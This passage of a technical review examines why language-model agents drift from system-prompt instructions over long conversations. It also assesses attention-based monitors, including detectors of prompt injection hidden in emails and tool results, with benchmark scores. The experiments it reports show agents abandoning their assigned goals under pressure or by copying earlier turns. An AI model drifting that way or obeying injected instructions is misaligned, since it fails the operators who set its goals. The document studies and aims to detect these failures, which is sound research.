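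The repeated token kept the distance between the system prompt and the agent's decisions the same, so the result is good evidence against pure dilution. Scores were lower in every case except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. But a long run of identical tokens is unusual, and models may give it less attention than ordinary text.

The results with random strings seem to support the imitation explanation, but an agent that copied the strings couldn't use its trading tools, so it received the highest drift score even though it hadn't adopted another goal. Most of the correlations with the original results weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Emptying the history doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it removes both the competing tokens and the examples.

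Drift also varied with the goal. In a separate test, messages pressed the agent to abandon its goal, which the system prompt stated only once, without emphasis. Agents told to maximise profit had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Differences between the messages used in the two cases may explain some of the gap, but the models' preferences could also have made the profit goal easier to abandon.

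In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Given a profit goal and messages pushing for lower emissions, all of them stayed very close to their goal for 30 steps. The researchers then gave the same models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further in the same direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal in the system prompt.

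Both histories had the same number of steps, but Qwen and Gemini drifted only after the bad one, so the content of the history must have mattered. In another test, histories with a 32-step first phase caused more drift than those with a 16-step one, which fits both explanations because a longer history contains more tokens and more examples. Models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they had to rank patients by insurance status, so inherited drift depends on the task.

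In the most revealing test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt to ask for lower emissions, without adding a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal.

Qwen and Claude seemed to follow their system prompts very reliably in the original 30-step test, but the reversal suggests that much of this reliability came from imitating their own earlier actions. Imitation can therefore preserve an instruction as well as undermine it, and a model that has complied for 30 steps may be paying little attention to the prompt. However, when the history contradicts the current system prompt, a model could reasonably interpret the conflict in more than one way.

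With reasoning enabled, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did switch to the new goal. This counts against the prediction that attention to instructions fades similarly in similar models, since the versions with and without reasoning received the same kind of history and prompt. But reasoning might help because the model restates its goal just before acting, which would work like a reminder. The result is difficult to explain by context length, but it is compatible with a role for attention.

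The evidence is mixed on whether drifting models generally return to their default behaviour or copy their context. Li and colleagues found that their agent adopted the other speaker's instruction, which suggests copying. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2024 study in which models eventually reverted to their default response patterns, as the dilution account predicts. Often both tendencies lead to the same behaviour. For example, once a model has used its default bullet points, they become part of the context it can copy.

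### Gradual and sudden violations

The prompt's share of attention usually shrinks gradually over a long conversation, but compliance doesn't have to decline gradually too. In Liu's retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B performed almost perfectly until attention to the hidden sentence fell to about 35%, below which performance dropped quickly. If instructions have similar thresholds, a gradual loss of attention could cause a sudden violation.

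A small exploratory analysis examined 26 dialogues of up to 50 turns with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some of the dialogues tested a ban on contractions such as "don't". The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 of the 26, and in 20 of those, compliance dropped sharply instead of declining slowly, most often around turn 10.

The analysis is weak evidence against gradual drift. It covered one model family and recorded the models' internal states only every five turns, so a decline over three or four turns could look like a jump. All 12 safety dialogues used adversarial prompts, which may have caused the change directly. A ban on contractions also tends to produce sudden violations, because the first contraction breaks the rule.

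The gradual decline in Gamage's averages doesn't contradict these results, since an average over many trials can decline smoothly even if every violation is sudden. Suppose a model that is still following a rule has a 10% chance of breaking it in each round, and keeps breaking it from then on. Average compliance would be 59% after five rounds, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty.

Researchers would need to follow the same conversations from round to round to tell these patterns apart. They should also use a score with several levels, such as the number of bullet points per 100 words. Gamage tested different depths in separate trials and did not adjust for response length, so the published averages can't show how individual conversations changed.

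Some drift also begins too early for dilution to be a plausible cause. In an example from Dongre and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded its word limit in rounds 2 and 3 as the user made conflicting requests about style, while GPT-4.1 kept to the limit. A reminder in round 4 brought Llama back under the limit. This is only one conversation, but the context was still short when the drift began, so the conflicting requests are a more likely cause than the amount of text.

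### How dilution and imitation could work together

Dilution and imitation can occur together, because a model that attends to the replies it copies may attend less to the system prompt.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured this shift in agents. As the context grew, attention to the agent's previous replies increased, attention to the system prompt decreased, and attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. They averaged attention over all heads in the last layer and counted the first three tokens separately as attention sinks.

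An agent writes another reply in every round, so its replies would receive a growing total share of attention even if it attended equally to every token, and these totals alone don't show imitation. The token at a given position in the new reply also attended unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in earlier replies. For example, the tenth token of a new reply might attend to tokens 5 to 15 of each earlier one. This pattern would make sense if the agent were reusing the structure of its replies, whereas dilution gives no reason to expect it.

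Removing old replies improved the agents' performance. Qwen3-8B averaged 54 over eight tasks with its complete history and 69 when the software periodically cleared all but the latest round. Clearing the history also reduced attention to matching positions in earlier replies and increased attention to the system prompt. Because clearing removes both competing tokens and examples, the improvement doesn't show which mattered more.

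Imitation and dilution could therefore reinforce each other. As the system prompt receives less attention, the model becomes more likely to break a rule for the first time. The violation then stays in the context, where the model can copy it and where it may draw more attention than ordinary text. This leaves less attention for the prompt and makes the next violation more likely.

In an invented example, each token of a 200-token prompt gets 20 times as much attention as an ordinary later token. After 10,000 later tokens, the prompt's share of attention is 29%. If 1,000 of those later tokens belong to replies that break a rule, and the model attends to them ten times as strongly because it is about to write something similar, the prompt's share falls to 17%, although the context is the same length.

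This combined account could explain several results that pure dilution cannot. Neutral padding would do little harm because it contains nothing to copy. Violations could appear suddenly and then persist. A rule that the model visibly follows in every response, such as including an incident ID, could become more stable over time, while obeying a ban would leave no obvious example to copy. But the account could fit many possible results, so it needs a direct test.

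Boosting attention to the system prompt improves compliance, which shows that this attention can influence what a model does, but not that falling attention causes drift. Boosting also helps in single exchanges, where the prompt hasn't had time to lose attention, so the benefit doesn't have to come from reversing a loss. It could also strengthen the instruction enough to overcome drift caused by the model imitating earlier turns, even if diluted attention played no part in that drift.

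*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* attributes instruction drift to the dilution of attention. It supports the claim that dilution weakens the prompt's trace in the hidden states better than the claim that the weaker trace lowers compliance. Its length-dependent attention boost had no clear advantage over a constant one, as one would expect if extra attention simply makes instructions stronger.

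A more decisive experiment would vary the content of the history and the system prompt's share of attention separately. Researchers could write three histories of equal length, one in which the model always follows a rule, one in which it often breaks the rule, and one with neutral replies. They could then adjust attention while the model runs so that the system prompt receives the same share in all three. If the history with violations still caused more drift, imitation would have an effect that the prompt's share of attention can't explain. If the difference disappeared, imitation would work mainly by taking attention away from the prompt. Repeating the test at several lengths would show how much dilution adds when the model has no violations to copy.

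## Attention weights as a signal of drift

A drop in the system prompt's share of attention could be a useful warning of instruction drift even if it doesn't cause the drift. The share would only have to be lower before replies that break a rule than before replies that follow it. The software running the model could then add a reminder, or pause an agent before it acts.

### What the raw share measures

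The simplest monitor would record the prompt attention share, π(*t*), before each reply and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. With a 200-token prompt, a threshold of 2%, and a head that gives all tokens the same logit, the alarm goes off after 9,800 later tokens. If the prompt's logits are higher by 3, it goes off after about 197,000. In both cases, the alarm depends mostly on the number of tokens, not on whether the model is following its rules.

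The dilution formula shows how to correct for this. It implies that the odds of the share, π/(1 − π), equal *Pe*^*b*/*t*. Dividing the odds by *P*/*t* gives a length-corrected share:

$$\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{P/t}=e^{b}$$

The corrected value is the attention that an average prompt token receives, divided by the attention that an average later token receives. For a 100-token prompt, a share of 5% after 2,000 later tokens gives a corrected value of 1.05, and a share of 1% after 10,000 gives 1.01. The raw share has fallen by 80%, but the corrected value has hardly changed. If the share after 10,000 tokens were 0.3%, the corrected value would be 0.30, and the dilution of attention across more tokens couldn't explain the fall on its own.

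An attention sink can make the correction inaccurate. In the earlier example of a sink that counts as much as 20,000 ordinary tokens, the corrected value rises from 0.09 after 2,000 tokens to 0.5 after 20,000, although *b* is zero throughout. It's safer to leave sinks out of the calculation and compare the average attention per prompt token with the average per later token.

In their multi-round maths problems, Lin and colleagues divide the average attention on the facts the user has supplied by the average attention on the model's own earlier commitments, then take the logarithm. A drift monitor could use the same calculation to compare attention on the system prompt with attention on earlier replies that broke a rule. This would suit drift caused by the model imitating those replies.

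*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) corrects for length differently. For each head, the method finds the smallest set of tokens that together receive half of the attention. It then divides the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole context. This works poorly in a head with a strong attention sink, because a sink token with more than half of the attention would be the only token in the set, and the constraint would score zero.

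By contrast, *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) proposes a live monitor that includes the average last-layer attention weight on the prompt's tokens, without correcting for length. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be 1/(*P* + *t*), which falls as *t* grows. The monitor also tracks how far the hidden state has moved from its value at the end of the prompt and whether the model has become overconfident in its next token.

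### The baseline to beat

Even a corrected attention share may not predict violations. Because drift tends to increase with conversation length, anything that changes steadily with length will look predictive. In Gamage's experiment, Mistral Large 3 broke the ban on bullet points more often in later rounds, so a monitor that only counted rounds would have some success at predicting violations.

Detection studies usually report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random violation gets a higher alarm score than a random non-violation. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With equal numbers of trials at Gamage's six depths, the round counter would reach an AUROC of 0.70 for the bullet-point rule. An attention monitor that scores 0.70 on the same data might therefore be measuring only the length of the conversation.

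### Attention and the information that survives

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* compares attention to the prompt with the prompt's trace in the hidden states. In Pythia-160m, attention predicted the trace's rate of decay only between about steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run.

Before that phase of training, attention weights don't capture information relayed through later tokens. In layer 11 of the untrained network, the direct path weakened about 17-fold as distance increased 64-fold, but the whole trace, which includes relayed information, weakened only about fourfold. After that phase, attention sinks dominate the weights.

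The mismatch also appears in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, where relay is impossible. Over the last doubling of length, attention to the prompt fell by about 36%, while the trace shrank by about 15%. The value vectors, which the attention share does not measure, contribute to the difference.

Fitting a separate bonus to each head of the trained Pythia model produced another mismatch. In the median head, attention to a typical prompt token still fell roughly as *t*^(−0.33), but the prompt's trace no longer shrank. A monitor tracking attention in that head would have reported a loss that hadn't occurred, although the mismatch could be smaller in an undamaged model.

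These results show that raw attention is a poor measure of how much of an ordinary sentence a small base model retains. They don't establish whether raw attention predicts rule violations in a chat model, where an operator might find a few attention heads that do track the instructions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before chat models became common, researchers disagreed about what attention weights reveal. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied small recurrent networks that used attention for tasks such as classifying text. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. Very different weights could also produce almost the same prediction.

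Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that replacing the attention weights for one example isn't a fair test, because a model learns those weights together with its other parameters. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. When they trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, the new weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model.

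A monitor only needs attention weights to correlate reliably with drift, so it could work even if Jain and Wallace are right that those weights don't explain a model's predictions. But the weak correlations they found between attention weights and other measures of feature importance are a reason to test each monitor on the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) corrects raw attention weights by multiplying each one by the length of the vector that the head would add for that token. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.50 and a vector of length 0.1, the prompt has a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 2, and the remaining text has a weight of 0.45 and a vector of length 1. The prompt's raw share is 5%, but its corrected share is 0.10/0.60, or 17%.

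In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) treat attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers. They calculate how much information could flow from each input token to a later position through all the layers, including information relayed through other tokens. However, the method uses only the weights, so an attention sink, which receives high attention but contributes little information, still looks important.

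In Pythia-160m, weighting attention by vector length predicted the fading of the prompt's trace only in the same short phase as raw attention did. This measure leaves out prompt information relayed through later tokens. It also ignores the vectors' direction, so it doesn't detect when contributions cancel each other.

### A test in robots

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention to an instruction predicts success. Its models control a robot arm by predicting future video frames and movements from a camera image and an instruction. In one scene, a black scanner and a multicoloured scanner are on the table, so the robot has to use the colour word in the instruction to pick up the right one.

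The researchers measured attention from the image to the words that distinguish one instruction from another, averaged over all heads in all 30 layers. They compared it with the success rate over 20 attempts per instruction, using 24 instructions and two versions of the model (48 observations). The rank correlation was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.21.

Attention also changed inconsistently when training improved the models. One round of training raised success on a closely related set of 36 instructions from 7% to 45% without significantly changing attention to the distinguishing words. In a version trained for longer, attention to these words fell by 21%, although a linear classifier could identify the instructed object from the model's hidden states much more accurately than before training. A different training method raised attention by 17% and success from 5%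 to 65% on another benchmark.

Ji and colleagues don't rule out a role for attention. The confidence interval is wide, the analysis pools two versions of the model, and the average could hide an effect in particular heads. They also didn't change attention directly.

The result is weak evidence about long conversations because these models process the instruction through a separate attention operation that covers only the instruction and the robot's state, so a growing conversation can't draw attention away from it. The study does show that an average over all heads can miss a very large improvement in instruction following.

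### Detecting injected instructions

Attention monitors have worked best in computer security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, such as an email or a web page. If the model's attention moves from the real instruction to the hidden one, a monitor could detect the shift before the model replies.

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a detector that monitors selected attention heads. To choose the heads, they prompted a model with an instruction to say a random word and placed a random sentence after the instruction. They then added a second instruction to ignore the first, and kept only the heads whose attention to the original instruction dropped by much more than its normal variation. In Llama 3 8B, only about three of 1,024 heads (0.3%) qualified.

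At the last token before the reply, the detector measures the instruction's share of attention and averages it over these heads. In four of the five models tested, the instruction was in the system prompt, so this score is π(*t*) in a few selected heads. On two collections of normal and attacked inputs, the detector's AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every model.

The choice of heads mattered a great deal. For Llama 3 on one of the collections, the AUROC was 0.99 with the selected heads, 0.82 with all heads, and 0.87 with an even stricter selection. *BASIS* (2026) reports perfect average scores on six models for both Attention Tracker and its own attention-based detector, on tasks such as summarisation and reading comprehension.

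Hung and colleagues also found that longer data lowered the score only slightly and concluded that length has little effect. This makes sense for short inputs and heads that strongly favour the instruction. With an advantage of 3, for example, a 200-token instruction still has 89% of the attention after 500 tokens. But dilution would eventually lower the score in these heads too.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeated the test with agents. It compared Attention Tracker with its own method, AttnDA, which weights each attention head by how well it separates attacks from normal inputs. The table shows the average AUROC over five models.

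| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on artificial examples | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and messaging agents) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing, and its scores for normal and attacked inputs largely overlapped. These inputs were much longer than the short prompts, which may be part of the reason, since the score isn't corrected for length. But they also contained structured tool results, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

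The success of AttnDA suggests that the attention weights did contain a signal. In Qwen2-1.5B, about 42% of heads attended more to the user's task when an injection was present. Attention Tracker discards these heads, while AttnDA can use them. A drift monitor that only checks for falling attention to the system prompt could also miss useful heads whose attention rises.

AttnDA's score of 0.94 depended on training with AgentDojo examples. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on other data, its AUROC on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. The weights it learned from AgentDojo were almost unrelated to those it learned from the other data. These figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo test used only 51 examples.

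Detecting an injection is in one important respect easier than predicting drift, because the attacked input contains a specific rival instruction, while a conversation may drift without one. The detectors also predict whether an injection is present, not whether the model will follow it. Hung and colleagues found that more successful types of attack reduced attention to the instruction more, but they compared types of attack, not individual replies.

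### Attention to constraints in reasoning models

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes evidence closer to instruction drift. The researchers measured attention to a prompt's constraints as models wrote their answers, with and without reasoning first. When reasoning made compliance worse, attention to the constraints was generally lower. When reasoning helped, attention often rose as the answer began.

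The researchers describe this as a general trend across hundreds of samples. A trend can hold on average even if individual cases overlap too much for attention to give a useful warning of drift. Reasoning also adds text between the prompt and the answer, so dilution could explain some of the lower attention. A fairer comparison would use successful and failed answers that follow equally long reasoning.

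### Other ways to detect drift

A classifier that reads hidden states can also pick up relayed information. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, a simple one reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.99 on data similar to its training data, but averaged only 0.58 on other datasets, compared with 0.79 for AttnDA. Attention may generalise better because it contains less information about the topic, and a classifier can mistake the topic for a sign of an attack.

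The robot study gives weak evidence in favour of hidden states. After accounting for differences between the two model versions, a one-standard-deviation increase in a classifier's accuracy at identifying the instructed object was associated with about three times the odds of success. This result was only just statistically significant, and the correlations within each version, 0.32 and 0.33, were not significant.

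Another option is to check the reply after the model has written it. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) proposes a detector that reads only the hidden states of the completed reply, so the much longer prompt doesn't drown out the signal. The detector can still block a bad reply before the user sees it. In an agent, the same check could run after the model writes a tool call and before the software executes it.

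The most direct method is to test the model's behaviour. The software can copy the conversation, ask a probe question in the copy like those in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and score the answer without disturbing the real conversation. Each test requires an extra reply, but the method works with closed models and measures whether the model follows the rule.

A script can check whether a real reply follows a formatting rule, so even a probe question is unnecessary. An attention monitor would be more valuable for rules that a script can't check, but people would then have to judge the replies used to test the monitor.

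### Practical limits

For closed models, Hung and colleagues suggest that the provider could release an aggregate score instead of the attention weights, which would be enough for a simple monitor. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for coding agents that compares each user prompt with examples of good requests and known failure modes, so it doesn't need attention weights. It can flag a risky request, but it can't detect whether the model is still following its system prompt.

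Storing the weights, which fast attention software avoids, also raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes in Kawasaki and Lee's tests with an input of 2,048 tokens. The table of weights grows with the square of the input's length, so an input ten times longer would need roughly 790 gigabytes for the table alone. The hidden-state classifier needed 2.2 gigabytes in total at 2,048 tokens.

However, a monitor needs only the weights from one token before each reply, not the whole table, and the number of these weights grows in proportion to the context length. Fast attention software already computes the total that softmax divides by. If it returned that total, the monitor could recompute the logits of just the prompt's tokens and obtain π(*t*) with little computation, so the obstacle is mainly one of engineering.

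Choosing the heads is harder because, with a thousand heads and only a few dozen recorded violations, some will seem predictive by chance. Operators therefore have to test their selection on new conversations. They may also need to choose again for each type of task, as the AgentDojo results suggest. Models with sliding windows or linear attention also have fewer layers to choose from.

Violations may also be rare enough to make false alarms a problem. Suppose 2% of replies break a rule, and a monitor catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of compliant replies. In 1,000 replies, it would catch 18 violations and raise 98 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a short reminder, but probably not if it stops an agent and calls a person.

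### A test of the signal

A useful experiment would record a current open-weight chat model's attention before every reply in several hundred long conversations and agent runs. The system prompt should contain rules that a script can check, including some that apply to every reply and some that apply only once, late in the run. Researchers should also vary the text between the prompt and the reply, so that conversations of the same length have different amounts of rule-breaking in their history.

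The monitor would predict the first violation of each rule. Later violations are easier to predict, because the model may be imitating the first. Recording attention before every reply would avoid the five-turn gaps in the 26-dialogue analysis.

Researchers could then compare these predictors on conversations that they hadn't used to choose heads or train classifiers:

1. The number of tokens and rounds, and which rule is at stake.
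2. The same information plus the raw prompt attention share.
3. The same information plus the length-corrected share in selected heads, with and without weighting by vector length.
4. The same information plus a classifier that reads hidden states.
5. The same information plus the answer to a probe question.

The comparison should include replies at matched lengths, where counting tokens can't help detect drift. If the corrected share adds nothing there, operators could just count tokens. The comparison should also include rules and tasks that were absent from the data used to choose the heads, because if the corrected share works only for familiar rules, operators would need new examples of violations for every system prompt.

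The last stage should test whether the alarms improve behaviour. In one group of conversations, a low corrected share would trigger a reminder. A second group would get the same number of reminders on a fixed schedule. Unlike the trigger in the ADHD study, an attention monitor might react before the behaviour changes, but to be useful it would have to prevent more first violations than the fixed schedule does.
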